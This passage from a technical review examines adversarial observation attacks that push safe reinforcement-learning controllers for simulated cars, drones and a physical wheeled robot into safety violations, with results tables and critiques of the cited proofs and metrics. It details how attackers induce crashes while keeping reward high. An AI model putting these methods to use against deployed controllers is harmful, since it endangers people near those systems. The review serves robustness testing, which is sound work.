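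A policy π is tempting if V_r(π) > V_r(π*), where V_r is the expected return and π* is the safe policy with the highest expected return. A policy is safe if its expected cost is at most κ. Every tempting policy exceeds this limit, because no safe policy has a higher expected return than π*.

A victim under attack behaves like some other policy in the same environment. If the victim is the safe policy with the highest return and an attack raises that return, the resulting behaviour is "tempting", meaning that it has a higher return than any safe policy, so it must break the safety limit. The attacker doesn't need to know what the limit is or which events count towards it.

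The proof doesn't establish by how much the victim will exceed the limit. If the limit on collisions at the junction is 0.01, the best safe policy is to always take the planned route. An attack that diverted the robot to the shortcut on 2.5% of its visits would raise the return from 8 to 8.01 and the collision probability to about 0.017.

The proof also doesn't cover a victim that is worse than the best safe policy. For example, a poorly trained robot might wait on 10% of its visits and take the planned route on the rest, for an average return of 7.2. An attack that stopped it from waiting would raise its average return to 8 without breaking the limit.

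Liu and colleagues also proved that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy exactly reaches the cost limit. A policy below the limit could follow a tempting policy in a small share of episodes and get more reward without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 0.02 on collision probability at the junction, the robot could reach the limit by taking the shortcut on 3.4% of its visits, for a return of about 8.01. The proof assumes that a policy can choose at random, at the start of an episode, how to behave for the rest of it.

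The victims in the experiments had an average cost limit of 5 per episode, but without an attack their costs were between 0 and 4.6. Because they did not use their full allowance, they were not quite the best safe policies that the proof describes, so experiments were needed to find out whether the attack would work on them.

### Results on six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" on two tasks each. In the Run tasks, the robot earned reward for progress along a corridor and incurred a cost for each step outside the corridor or above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for moving quickly around a circle that lay partly outside the safe region. The robot could therefore earn more reward by violating the constraint, either by speeding in Run or by following the whole circle in Circle.

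For each task, they trained five victims with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty on safety cost during training, and ran each victim for 50 episodes per attack. Each cell below gives the average return followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | ε | No attack | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward | MAD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 | 501 / 0.0 | 553 / 17 |
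| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 | 351 / 48 | 347 / 21 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 | 692 / 7.1 | 700 / 2.2 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 | 181 / 4.9 | 404 / 30 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 | 265 / 42 | 659 / 14 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 | 178 / 4.9 | 184 / 4.9 |

On Car-Run, both attacks raised the average cost from 0.16 to 184 and the return from 561 to 625. An episode lasted 200 steps, so if all the cost came from speeding, the car was over the limit for 92% of the episode. It may not have been far over, because reward on this task mainly measures distance covered and the return rose by only 11%, so the car probably drove about 11% faster on average.

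Liu and colleagues count an attack as stealthy as long as it does not lower the expected return. The maximum-reward attack met this definition on four of the six tasks. The maximum-cost attack met it only on Car-Run, although it cut the return by less than 2% on three other tasks.

Without an attack, the return on Car-Run had a standard deviation of about 1, so a rise of 64 would be obvious to anyone who also checked for unusually high returns. On Ant-Circle, the rise of 46 would be harder to notice in a single episode, because the standard deviation was already 29.

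### When the return collapses too

On Drone-Circle, the return fell from 707 to 153 under the maximum-cost attack and to 122 under the maximum-reward attack. An operator would almost certainly notice either drop. On Car-Circle, both attacks cut the return by at least a third.

An 83% fall in total reward is strange for an attack that tries to maximise reward. By the same argument as for cost, an attack with an exact reward critic and a perfect search could not lower the expected discounted return, because the attacker could always report the truth. Discounting might explain a small fall in the undiscounted total, but hardly one this large. More likely, the critic overestimated the reward of actions the drone had rarely taken, or the search stopped at a poor solution.

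Errors in the critics may also explain why the maximum-reward attack often caused more safety cost than the maximum-cost attack. On Car-Circle, for example, the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 89, compared with 39 for the maximum-cost attack. Violations are rare in an unattacked victim's runs, so those runs give a critic less information about cost than about reward.

The ranking of the two attacks changed with the training algorithm. Against Car-Circle victims trained with CVPO, another safe reinforcement learning method, the maximum-cost attack caused an average cost of 98 and the maximum-reward attack 52. Liu and colleagues also tried weighted mixtures of the two objectives and found no clearly best weighting. They concluded that the result depends heavily on the quality of each critic. An operator testing a victim should therefore run both attacks.

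### Why MAD can leave the victim safe

The MAD attack, which tries to maximize the change in the victim's action, cut the return on Car-Run from 561 to 501 but left the cost near zero, while random noise raised it to 17. The constraint on this task mainly limits speed, and a car that covers less ground is usually slower. On Car-Circle, MAD cut the return by 60%, and the average cost stayed just under the limit of 5. Both results fit Liu and colleagues' suggestion that losing reward can keep a robot away from danger.

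An attack that explicitly minimised the return had a similar effect. It lowered the return to 497 on Car-Run, 265 on Drone-Run, 498 on Ant-Run and 68 on Ant-Circle, but no average safety cost exceeded 1.2.

MAD did raise the drones' safety cost, though, to 48 on Drone-Run and 42 on Drone-Circle. On Drone-Circle, it caused more cost than either of the attacks designed for safety. A car that receives the wrong command can often just slow down, while a drone may drift or lose control. When most large errors are dangerous, an attacker can do a lot of damage without predicting which errors are dangerous.

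Liu and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of MAD that perturbs observations only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised the safety cost on Car-Circle from 4.9 under ordinary MAD to 22, and on Car-Run from near zero to 3.7. But on Drone-Run it caused a cost of only 1.8, compared with 48 for ordinary MAD.

### Adversaries that practise causing collisions

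An attacker can avoid the mistake in the lane-and-bridge example by training on runs it is already attacking. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make a simulated car collide during a left turn across oncoming traffic. The adversary's critic learns to estimate how much danger follows if the attack continues, so it can give a high value to a state that is dangerous only under further attack.

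The adversary may perturb only a few observations per episode. At each step, it chooses whether to attack and which action to make the car take. A separate procedure then searches for a perturbation within the budget that produces this action. The adversary receives the true observation, the action the car would otherwise take and the number of attacks left. During training, the episode ends once no attacks are left, so the adversary doesn't train on long stretches in which it can do nothing.

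With at most three perturbations per episode, the car collided in more than 90% of episodes in most of the tested traffic conditions. The few seconds when the car crosses the oncoming lane matter far more than the rest of the drive, so perturbing every observation would mostly make the attack easier to detect. The attacker sees only the victim's observations and actions, but it has to train against the victim, which in reality would require causing many crashes or having a good simulator.

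Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, also reward their adversary only for collisions. They argue that an adversary trained to minimise a driving policy's reward may just reduce comfort or efficiency instead of causing collisions.

### Attacks on teams

In a team, agents that receive true observations may compensate for the mistakes of those that don't. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the two critic-based attacks to this case. The attacker first looks for actions by the compromised agents that still have a high predicted value after the other agents make their best small corrections. It then perturbs the compromised agents' observations so that they take those actions. Like Liu and colleagues' attacks, this one requires access to the victims' weights and critics.

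In one test, six agents controlled a pair of simulated robot hands, and the attacker could perturb the observations of three of them. Without an attack, victims trained with the MAPPO-Lagrangian algorithm had an average return of 619 and a safety cost of 0. The team version of the maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 21.4 and the return to 627. The original version, which ignores the other agents' corrections, raised the cost to 18.6. MAD and random noise caused no cost.

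The attack's advantage over random noise was much smaller for other victims. For a team trained with MACPO, noise raised the cost from 66 to 129, and the team version of the maximum-cost attack raised it to 130. The two differed mainly in the return, which fell from 526 to 497 under noise but rose to 538 under the attack. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, neither critic always produced the stronger attack. The cost critic worked better against most teams on the hand task, while the reward critic caused more violations on a simulated running robot.

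### An attack learned from safe demonstrations

All of these attackers need the victim's weights, its critics or a chance to practise against it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that needs none of these, nor a statement of the safety constraint. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe, unattacked behaviour. It also needs the task's reward and an environment that matches the victim's, where it can train its own policy.

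The attack combines three learned parts:

- **A constraint score** estimates how likely a state is to be forbidden. The attacker trains a learner on the task and compares the states it visits with those in the recordings. If a state brings reward but the demonstrator never goes there, the demonstrator was probably avoiding it for safety.
- **A substitute policy** predicts how the victim will respond to a false observation. It comes from the same training, in which the learner comes to imitate the demonstrator by avoiding states with a high constraint score.
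- **A dynamics model** predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It links the victim's response to the constraint score, which depends on states instead of actions.

Together, these parts let the attacker estimate how a small change in the observation will affect the danger of the next state. The attacker computes the perturbation on its own models and relies on the victim to respond as the substitute does. Unlike a cost critic, which estimates all future cost, the combination predicts only one step ahead. The attacker can still push a car over a speed limit by repeatedly choosing the perturbation that brings the next state closer to the limit.

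The experiments covered five tasks (Car-Run, Car-Circle, Drone-Run, Drone-Circle and the driving simulator MetaDrive) with three budgets each. The attack caused a higher average cost than every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions, but these baselines were all forms of random noise and so were easy to beat. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks are a harder comparison because they had access to the victim's weights and critics. The new attack beat both of them in seven conditions, including all three on MetaDrive.

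On MetaDrive, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest budget. The return was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three budgets, against 256.5 without an attack, so an operator watching only the return would see almost no change. But the cost on this task counts only the steps on which the car exceeds a speed limit of 10 km/h. An episode can last 1,001 steps, so a cost of about 12 could mean the car was speeding little more than 1% of the time.

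On Drone-Run, the return rose from 829 to 964 as the attacker's budget grew, while the cost rose from 9 to 256. The paper presents this as a case where the loss of safety is not visible in the return. However, it also reports a return of 1,137 for the unattacked victim, so the attack cut the return by at least 15%, a drop that a simple alarm might catch.

### What the constraint score adds

To test whether the constraint score mattered, the researchers replaced it with scores trained on the same states with shuffled labels, which removed the distinction between the demonstrator's states and the learner's. Here the attack used the victim's own gradients, so that errors in the substitute policy would not affect the comparison. The costs below are for ε = 0.10.

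| Task | Random noise | Shuffled score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 39 | 53 | 101 |
| Car-Run | 34 | 50 | 70 |
| Drone-Circle | 12 | 15 | 69 |
| Drone-Run | 129 | 84 | 267 |

The learned score did better than the shuffled score on every task, so it contained information about danger. On Car-Run, though, the shuffled score still gave much of the improvement over no attack. A perturbation that consistently pushes in one direction can be harmful even if the attacker chose the direction badly.

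An attacker could also skip the practice environment and push the victim away from the states in the recordings, though unfamiliar states are not necessarily unsafe. Three versions of this attack, each with a different measure of distance from the recorded states, used the substitute policy instead of the victim's gradients. The learned constraint score caused more safety cost than the best of these in 9 of the 12 conditions on the car and drone tasks. At ε = 0.10 on Drone-Circle, for example, the cost was 43 with the learned score and 18 with the best distance measure.

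### Where the attack fails

The attack did worse than random noise on Car-Run at ε = 0.05 and on Drone-Run at ε = 0.05 and 0.10, probably because the substitute policy predicted the victim's response badly. The learned score was still a useful estimate of danger. On Drone-Run at ε = 0.10, it led to a cost of 267 with the victim's own gradients but only 66 with the substitute policy.

On Car-Run, the constraint score is hard to learn because violations are rare. Only about one step in 2,000 of the held-out test data had a safety cost. The result can also be unreliable. For two additional Car-Run victims at ε = 0.10, an attack based on each victim's own recordings caused costs of 4.9 and 0, while an attack based on the other victim's recordings caused costs of 102 and 130.

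The main result of 12 out of 15 comes from one victim per task. In a wider test on the car and drone tasks, with 11 pairings of independently trained victims and three budgets, attacks based on the victim's own recordings beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions, while attacks based on another policy's recordings beat it in 25. The median safety cost was about the same with either source. Keeping the victim's recordings secret therefore gives little protection if recordings of another safe policy for the same task are available.

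The attacker might not know in advance whether an attack would work, because a poor constraint score or substitute policy may look acceptable on recorded data and still fail against the victim. The attacker could try several sets of recordings, but it could not tell which was best without observing the victim's behaviour under attack.

### When an early crash lowers the total cost

Many environments end an episode when the robot crashes, falls or leaves the course. A stronger attack can then produce a lower total safety cost than a weaker one, because the episode ends before the robot commits more violations.

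On Drone-Circle, as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At ε = 0.01, the total cost was 27 over an episode of almost 300 steps. At 0.264 per step, a 100-step episode would total about 26, although the drone would be breaking the constraint almost three times as often.

The total cost peaked between these budgets. It was 55 at ε = 0.05 and 43 at ε = 0.10. The paper's main results for Drone-Circle cover budgets up to 0.05, where total cost rises with the budget. Someone who saw only the totals at larger budgets might conclude that the victim had become more robust.

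Early crashes probably also help explain Liu and colleagues' results on the same task. Both of their critic-based attacks caused less total cost than MAD but also left the drone with less reward, as you would expect if its episodes were shorter. They didn't report how often episodes ended early, so we can't confirm this explanation from their results.

The effect can also distort what an attacker learns. On MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no safety cost. Suppose an attacker can either make the car speed for another 100 steps or make it crash at once. Speeding adds 100 to the total cost and the crash adds nothing, so an accurate maximum-cost attacker would avoid the crash.

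Reporting the cost per step and how often episodes end early, alongside the total cost, would reveal the problem but would not change the attacker's objective. To change the objective, a designer could assign a crash the largest total cost the robot could incur in the remaining steps. An attacker interested only in the probability of a crash could optimize for crashes directly instead of using the safety cost.

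### A test on a physical robot

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* also reports a test on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The researchers trained the victim on the robot itself. A network compresses the camera image to 128 numbers, which the victim observes along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1. It didn't alter the camera image or anything in the room, so it represents an attacker who has already broken into the robot's software.

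Each run lasted up to 300 steps and ended early if the robot left the track. The mean cost is the percentage of the 300 steps with a violation, where every step lost after leaving the track counts as a violation.

| Perturbation at ε = 0.1 | Access to the victim's networks | Segments ending off track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8% |
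| Demonstration-guided | None | 17 of 19 | 65% |
| Two versions of MAD, using the substitute policy | None | 10 of 25 | 31% and 35% |
| Maximum-cost | Cost critic | 3 of 10 | 23% |
| MAD | Policy weights | 5 of 5 | 84% |
| Demonstration-guided, using the victim's gradients | Policy weights | 5 of 5 | 82% |

The researchers tested random noise in only five runs, but if noise and the demonstration-guided attack were equally likely to drive the robot off the track, a split this extreme would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. They did not alternate the attacks, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected some comparisons. However, every session ended with a run without an attack, and the robot stayed on the track in all of those runs.

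The maximum-cost attack did poorly because its critic predicted nearly the same cost for every observation within the budget. Following the critic's gradient mainly reduced the robot's throttle. MAD was as effective as the demonstration-guided attack when both had access to the victim's weights. On a narrow track, almost any large steering error takes the robot off the course, so the attacker gains little from knowing which errors are dangerous. The learned constraint score made more difference when the attacker had to rely on the substitute policy.

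This robot's safety constraint covered only speed and turning rate, not leaving the track. The victim's reward included a penalty of 10 for leaving the track, so the attack also caused a loss of return that an operator could easily detect. Half of the attacked segments ended within 93 steps, so most of the 65% loss of return came from steps the robot never drove. The test shows that the attack can cause a physical failure without access to the victim's networks, but not that it can do so while keeping the return high.

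## Attacks that follow a temporal logic formula

Violations are often too rare to train a good cost critic, but a robustness score also registers near misses. If an attacker knows the victim's safety rule as a signal temporal logic formula, it can compute the score in any state and look for false observations that lower it. Jiang and colleagues built such an attack for tasks of the form

F φ_g ∧ G φ_c,

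where φ_g is a goal that the victim must reach at some point and φ_c is a safety condition that must always hold.

### The safety violation attack

In the white-box version, the attacker has the victim's policy π and a transition function p that predicts the next state. Writing ρ for the robustness score, the attacker first finds the most dangerous action for the next step:

u′ = argmin over actions u of ρ(p(s, u), φ_c).

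The attack then searches the permitted observations for one that brings the victim's action π(ŝ) as close as possible to u′. The search takes small gradient steps, as in PGD, but reduces the distance between the two actions instead of raising a loss.

Splitting the problem in two makes it easier to solve, but the attack can miss a dangerous action. Suppose a robot drives between two hazards, with 0.50 metres of clearance on its left and 0.52 on its right, and can move up to 0.1 metres sideways in one step. Moving fully left is the target action because it leaves the smallest clearance, 0.40 metres. If no permitted false observation makes the robot go left, the closest action to the target that the attacker can cause may be straight ahead, which leaves the clearance at 0.50. The attacker would choose it even if another permitted observation could send the robot fully right and cut the clearance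 to 0.42.

The white-box attack also looks only one step ahead, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Braking now hardly changes a heavy vehicle's next position, but it may determine whether the vehicle can stop in time. They suggest planning a sequence of actions instead.

### Attacking without the weights or the dynamics

An attacker who lacks the victim's weights trains a substitute policy on the same task, with the formula's score as the reward. If the transition function is unavailable, the attacker trains an adversary, a second policy that controls the robot directly and tries to satisfy F ¬φ_c, "eventually break the safety condition". The action the adversary would take in the current state becomes the target action u′. The black-box version uses both the substitute and the adversary, so it still requires the formula and an environment for training them.

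The adversary plans further ahead than the white-box attacker, but it assumes that the robot will obey every later command. Liu and colleagues' cost critic instead estimates cost as if the perturbations stop after the current step. In practice, an attacker with a small budget usually has partial control over later steps. The adversary might therefore lead a car onto a bridge, planning to swerve it over the edge, when no permitted observation would make the victim swerve.

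### Why a reward-focused attacker may push on the goal

Jiang and colleagues trained their main victims on the robustness score of the whole formula. At each step, the reward is the smaller of the best goal margin so far and the worst safety margin so far. Until the robot reaches the goal, the goal margin is negative. If the robot has stayed safe, its safety margin is positive, so the reward equals the goal margin. They conclude that an attacker who minimises this reward will obstruct the robot's progress to the goal instead of causing a safety violation.

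The five-step trajectory used earlier to explain the score shows how strong this effect can be. At step 2, the robot was 0.9 metres short of the goal area and 0.1 metres clear of the hazard, so the reward was −0.9. If an attack had pushed it 0.2 metres closer to the hazard, the safety margin would have been −0.1, but the reward would still have been −0.9. The hazard's radius is 0.5 metres, so the safety margin cannot fall below −0.5. A collision therefore cannot lower the reward at any step where the robot is more than 0.5 metres short of the goal area.

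But the argument covers only the reward at one step, while a reward-focused attacker usually minimises the expected sum of future rewards. The violation at step 2 would cap every later reward at −0.1, because the safety margin is the worst value so far. At step 4, when the robot reaches the goal, the reward would be −0.1 instead of 0.1. An attacker who could keep the robot 0.9 metres short of the goal would do better, since the reward would stay at −0.9. But if the attacker couldn't stop the robot from arriving, a collision might be the best way to reduce the return.

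Jiang and colleagues state as a theorem that their attack is more effective than reward-focused attacks at causing safety violations. The proof shows that the two attackers have different objectives, but it doesn't establish that either causes more violations. At the end of the proof, they acknowledge that their attack may not succeed on every trajectory, and they rely on experiments for the comparison.

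In one of these experiments, a reward-focused attack did better than the black-box safety violation attack. The victim had to balance a pole on a cart for five seconds while keeping the cart near the centre of its track, and to hold the pole almost vertical for one second early in the run. At ε = 0.03, the victim never satisfied its formula when attacked by an adversary trained to minimise reward, but satisfied it in 54% of runs under the safety violation attack. Jiang and colleagues explain that lowering the reward in this task directly causes failure. The comparison also favours the reward-focused attacker, because the formula includes the near-vertical pose, which the safety violation attack didn't target.

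### Violation rates by level of access

The main experiments used four tasks. In PointGoal, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid three hazards. In CarCircle, a car had to reach a set speed on a circular course without hitting a wall. The other two tasks were controlling the angle of a motor and controlling the speed and steering of a bicycle model. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the victim broke its safety constraint at ε = 0.15.

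| Attack | PointGoal | CarCircle | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violation, white-box | 74.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Safety violation, policy known | 62.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Safety violation, dynamics known | 52.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Safety violation, black-box | 38.6 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| Critic-based attack on reward, black-box | 7.6 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Learned attack on reward, black-box | 6.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
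| MAD, black-box | 11.4 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

Full access made the largest difference on CarCircle. Knowing only the policy or only the dynamics gave the attacker a violation rate of about 30%, but knowing both raised it to 90%. The attacker has to find both a dangerous target action and a false observation that makes the policy take it, so an error in either can make the attack fail.

The three comparison attacks all worked through substitutes, so it is fairest to compare them with the black-box version. On PointGoal, the black-box version caused more than three times as many violations as MAD. It beat the best comparison attack by 2.4 percentage points on CarCircle and 1.2 on the motor, but with 500 runs per attack, differences this small could be due to chance.

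On PointGoal, the two attacks on reward did little to stop the victim from reaching its goal, although they should have done so if such attacks mainly obstruct the goal. The victim reached its goal in more than 95% of runs without an attack, in 84% and 88% under the two attacks on reward, and in only 50% under the black-box safety violation attack. The low violation rates therefore come from weak attacks on reward, and a strong one might have caused more collisions.

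One likely reason for their weakness is a restriction that Jiang and colleagues imposed on every attack. The false observation had to give a higher goal score than the true one, so that an operator who computed progress from the sensor readings would see nothing wrong. This rules out many false observations that a reward-focused attacker might want to use. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Jiang, Liu and Kong, illustrates the intended contrast by showing sample trajectories in which an attack on reward keeps the robot away from its goal without causing a collision.

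The restriction makes the attack hard to notice only if the operator relies on those readings. Under the white-box attack at ε = 0.15, the victim reached its goal in only 19.6% of PointGoal runs and 4.8% of CarCircle runs, so anyone who checked whether the robot had arrived would soon notice a problem.

### Does the formula help more than a cost critic?

Jiang and colleagues also attacked eight victims trained with PPO-Lagrangian and three other constrained methods. They compared their black-box safety violation attack with Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, using a substitute critic so that the latter, too, worked without access to the victim. At ε = 0.15, the maximum-cost attack had a higher violation rate against all eight victims. On CarCircle, its rates were between 47% and 54%, compared with 18% to 22% for the safety violation attack.

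The maximum-cost attack led in 31 of 32 comparisons across all four budgets. The maximum-reward attack also led against all eight victims at ε = 0.15, sometimes narrowly. So knowing the formula gave the attacker no advantage over a learned estimate of cost when access to the victim was equal. The paper's claim that its black-box attack outperforms the baselines holds only for the two attacks on reward and MAD.

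The same tests also give mixed evidence for the claim that victims trained on a formula resist reward-focused attacks better than victims trained with constraints. On PointGoal, the critic-based attack on reward caused violations in 7.6% of runs against the formula-trained victim and in 13% to 18% against the constrained ones. On CarCircle, it caused violations in 16.8% of runs against the formula-trained victim and in 11% to 13% against the others. The victims differed in more than their reward, so any difference in violations might have another cause.

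### Scoring the sensor readings instead of the robot

Jiang and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if the sequence of altered observations has a negative safety score. The definition should use the true states instead. Suppose a robot is 0.55 metres from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 0.5 metres. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can report a distance of 0.45 metres. This attack succeeds under the definition, although the robot is still outside the hazard and may respond by turning away. If the robot were really at 0.45 metres and the attacker reported 0.55, the definition would count a real violation as a failed attack.

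The proof about reward-focused attacks has the same problem, because its attackers choose the observation with the lowest score. Neither attacker's objective refers to the state the robot reaches next.

The attack algorithm doesn't make this mistake, because it scores the next state that follows from the true state and the chosen action. The reported violation rates probably count real violations too, because each test run ended when the system reached its goal or broke its safety constraint. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, by an overlapping group of researchers, avoids the ambiguity by defining success as the safety cost of the robot's actual movements.

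### Inferring the formula from recorded runs

*Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know the safety formula at the start. The attacker writes a template with blanks, such as "the robot's x coordinate always stays between a and b", and fills them in using recorded runs. Researchers call this formula mining.

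The attacker first discards runs that contain a violation, then adjusts the thresholds until every remaining run satisfies the formula with as little margin as possible. The attacker loosens the responsible threshold if a run breaks the formula, and tightens the loosest threshold if all the runs satisfy it. The process stops when the smallest robustness score among the runs is close to zero.

In PointCircle, a robot earns reward for following a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, but two walls limit its x coordinate to between −1 and 1. The attacker inferred bounds of ±1.0086 from 100 episodes. For a simulated swimmer, it inferred a speed limit of 0.2265 metres per second, compared with a true limit of 0.2282. It also inferred sideways bounds of −0.936 and 1.013, compared with true bounds of ±1.

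The PointCircle bounds are slightly too wide, which is odd because thresholds of ±1 would already fit any run that stayed between the walls. The extra 9 millimetres or so may be slack left when the procedure stopped. The two bounds also match to six decimal places, which would be unlikely if they had been fitted separately to the left and right sides of real trajectories, so the procedure may have forced them to be symmetric.

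Mining finds the limits of where the victim goes, which may differ from the limits set by the safety rule. It worked well in PointCircle because the reward encourages the robot to move towards the walls. A cautious robot that never went beyond 0.6 would have produced bounds near ±0.6, and the attacker would have treated much of the safe area as forbidden.

This attacker also knows more than the paper's description suggests. The recorded runs include the safety cost at every step, and the attacker uses these costs to discard unsafe runs. It must also know which variables matter and what kind of limit applies to them. It could have used the same cost records to train a cost critic without any formula.

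### Choosing when to attack

The attacker also uses the mined formula to decide when to act. It keeps the last 20 robustness scores and perturbs the observation only when the current score is at or below their 10th percentile. Fan and colleagues intend this rule to concentrate the attack on moments near the safety boundary.

However, the rule compares the robot's current score with its recent scores, not with a fixed distance from the boundary. If the robot heads steadily towards a wall, each new score is the lowest of the 20, so the attack starts even if the wall is still far away. If the robot moves steadily away from a wall, the attack stays off even when the wall is very close.

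Once the rule triggers, the attack proceeds much like the safety violation attack, with the mined formula in place of the known one.

The paper's problem statement contains an error similar to the earlier one. It predicts the next state as f(ŝ, a′), where f is the transition function, ŝ is the false observation and a′ is the victim's action, as if the false observation had physically moved the robot. The correct prediction is f(s, a′), which starts from the true state s. If a robot 0.3 metres from a wall receives a reading of 0.1 and then moves 0.05 metres closer, its real clearance is 0.25 metres. The paper's formula gives 0.05. An attacker using that formula would prefer observations that look dangerous, which may prompt a well-trained victim to turn away. A later proof in the paper uses the correct form, so the error may not have affected the experiments.

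Fan and colleagues also argue that minimising the next step's score can work over many steps because the future depends only on the current state. The choice between the lane and the bridge showed that this doesn't follow.

### How much harm the mining attack caused

The results are clearest in PointCircle, where the victim succeeded in 96% of unattacked runs with an average safety cost of 1.3. With white-box access and a budget of 0.20, the attack caused violations in more than 90% of runs and raised the average cost above 400 in 1,000-step episodes.

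The PointGoal result is harder to interpret because the victim was already unsafe. It avoided violations in only 41% of its unattacked runs, even though it was trained with a cost limit of zero. The white-box attack reduced this to 10%. The rise in average cost, from 9.19 to more than 60, is stronger evidence that the attack did harm. The swimmer was also fairly unreliable, with a safety rate of 72% before any attack.

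The substitute policies were poor copies of their victims, which limits the black-box results. The swimmer's substitute had an average cost of 162, compared with 3.67 for the victim. On PointGoal, the attacker's adversary, trained to cause violations, had an average cost of 15.4 when it controlled the robot directly, far less than the white-box attack caused by deceiving the victim.

The paper also reports "attack efficiency", which it defines as the average episode cost divided by the perturbation budget. On PointGoal, a cost of 60 at a budget of 0.20 should give 300, but the printed value is 0.23. The other two tasks have the same problem:

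| Task | Budget | Reported average cost | Cost ÷ budget | Printed efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0.20 | Above 400 | Above 2,000 | 0.57 |
| PointGoal | 0.20 | Above 60 | Above 300 | 0.23 |
| Swimmer | 0.15 | Above 100 | Above 667 | 0.28 |

The printed values must therefore come from a different calculation, so the claimed five- to tenfold improvement in efficiency over other attacks has no clear meaning. Even the printed values don't always favour the new method. At the largest budget, its black-box version scored 0.01 on both PointCircle and PointGoal, while a simple gradient attack scored 0.06 and 0.03, although it used the victim's weights.

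Applying the definition correctly would create another problem, because the definition doesn't subtract the cost the victim incurs without an attack. On PointGoal, an attack with a budget of 0.01 that had no effect would score 9.19/0.01 = 919, about three times the score for a cost of 60 at a budget of 0.20. The definition also ignores how many steps the attacker perturbs, so it can't measure the benefit of choosing when to attack, which is one of the method's main claimed advantages.

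### Falsification

Engineers used robustness scores to search for failures before anyone used them to attack trained policies. This search, called falsification, looks for a run that violates a formula. A tester chooses starting conditions or inputs, simulates the system, computes the score, and uses an optimiser to choose the next attempt. A negative score means the tester has found a counterexample. If the search finds none, the system may still be unsafe, because the optimiser might have missed a violating run.

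A tester needs only one bad run and can restart the simulator as often as necessary, while an attacker needs a procedure that works during a real run, whatever state the victim reaches. The tester may also change things that the attacker cannot. Jiang and colleagues point out that one method based on reinforcement learning finds a dangerous sequence of control inputs without taking the system's own policy into account. An attacker would still have to find false observations that made the policy produce those inputs.

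Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, apply falsification to trained policies. They change the physical system instead of the observations, for example by making a car respond more strongly to steering commands. They look for the smallest change that makes a violation possible, since small changes are more likely to occur in practice, whereas an attacker fixes a budget and looks for the greatest harm within it.

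The outer layer of the search proposes a change to the system, and the inner layer looks for the run with the lowest robustness score under that change. The outer layer then uses the result to choose its next proposal. Each search allows 100 proposals, with 100 simulations per proposal.

They compared the two-layer search with existing tools that combine the score and the size of the change in a single objective, giving each method a total of 10,000 simulations. On Car-Run, one of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used, the smallest violating change was 0.191 on a normalised scale for the existing tool and 0.161 for the two-layer search. Adding a measure of the difference between the worst run and the original system's worst run reduced this to 0.156. On a lunar lander, the existing tool found no violation, while the two-layer searches found violating changes as small as 0.020.

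Under this work's definition, a policy fails to tolerate a change if any possible run violates the formula, however unlikely. An attacker who targets a property cares how likely the violation is, so a change that causes a crash once in a million runs would be almost useless as an attack, even though it would count as a falsification.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of the one with the lowest score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. A tester can nearly always produce a crash this way, but the crash reveals little about the system under test. The search therefore uses a probability model of disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other vehicles.

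A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reward that depends on how likely each disturbance is and whether a failure has occurred. If a run ends without a failure, the agent also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains. Like a robustness score, the miss distance guides the agent before it has found any failure.

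Suppose three gusts of wind, each with probability 0.1, together cause a drone to clip a building, while a single gust with probability 0.0001 drives it into the wall. Falsification ranks the single gust higher because the collision is deeper. Adaptive stress testing ranks the three gusts higher because they are more likely, with a combined probability of 0.001 if they are independent.

The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If 1,000 other sequences of gusts each added 0.0001 to the probability of a crash, they would add 0.1 in total, 100 times as much as the most likely sequence. A tester who wants the property value still has to compute or estimate it separately.

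Lee and colleagues used the method to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the results to its developers. They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, using a variant of the method that searches for situations in which a new system fails but an older one doesn't.

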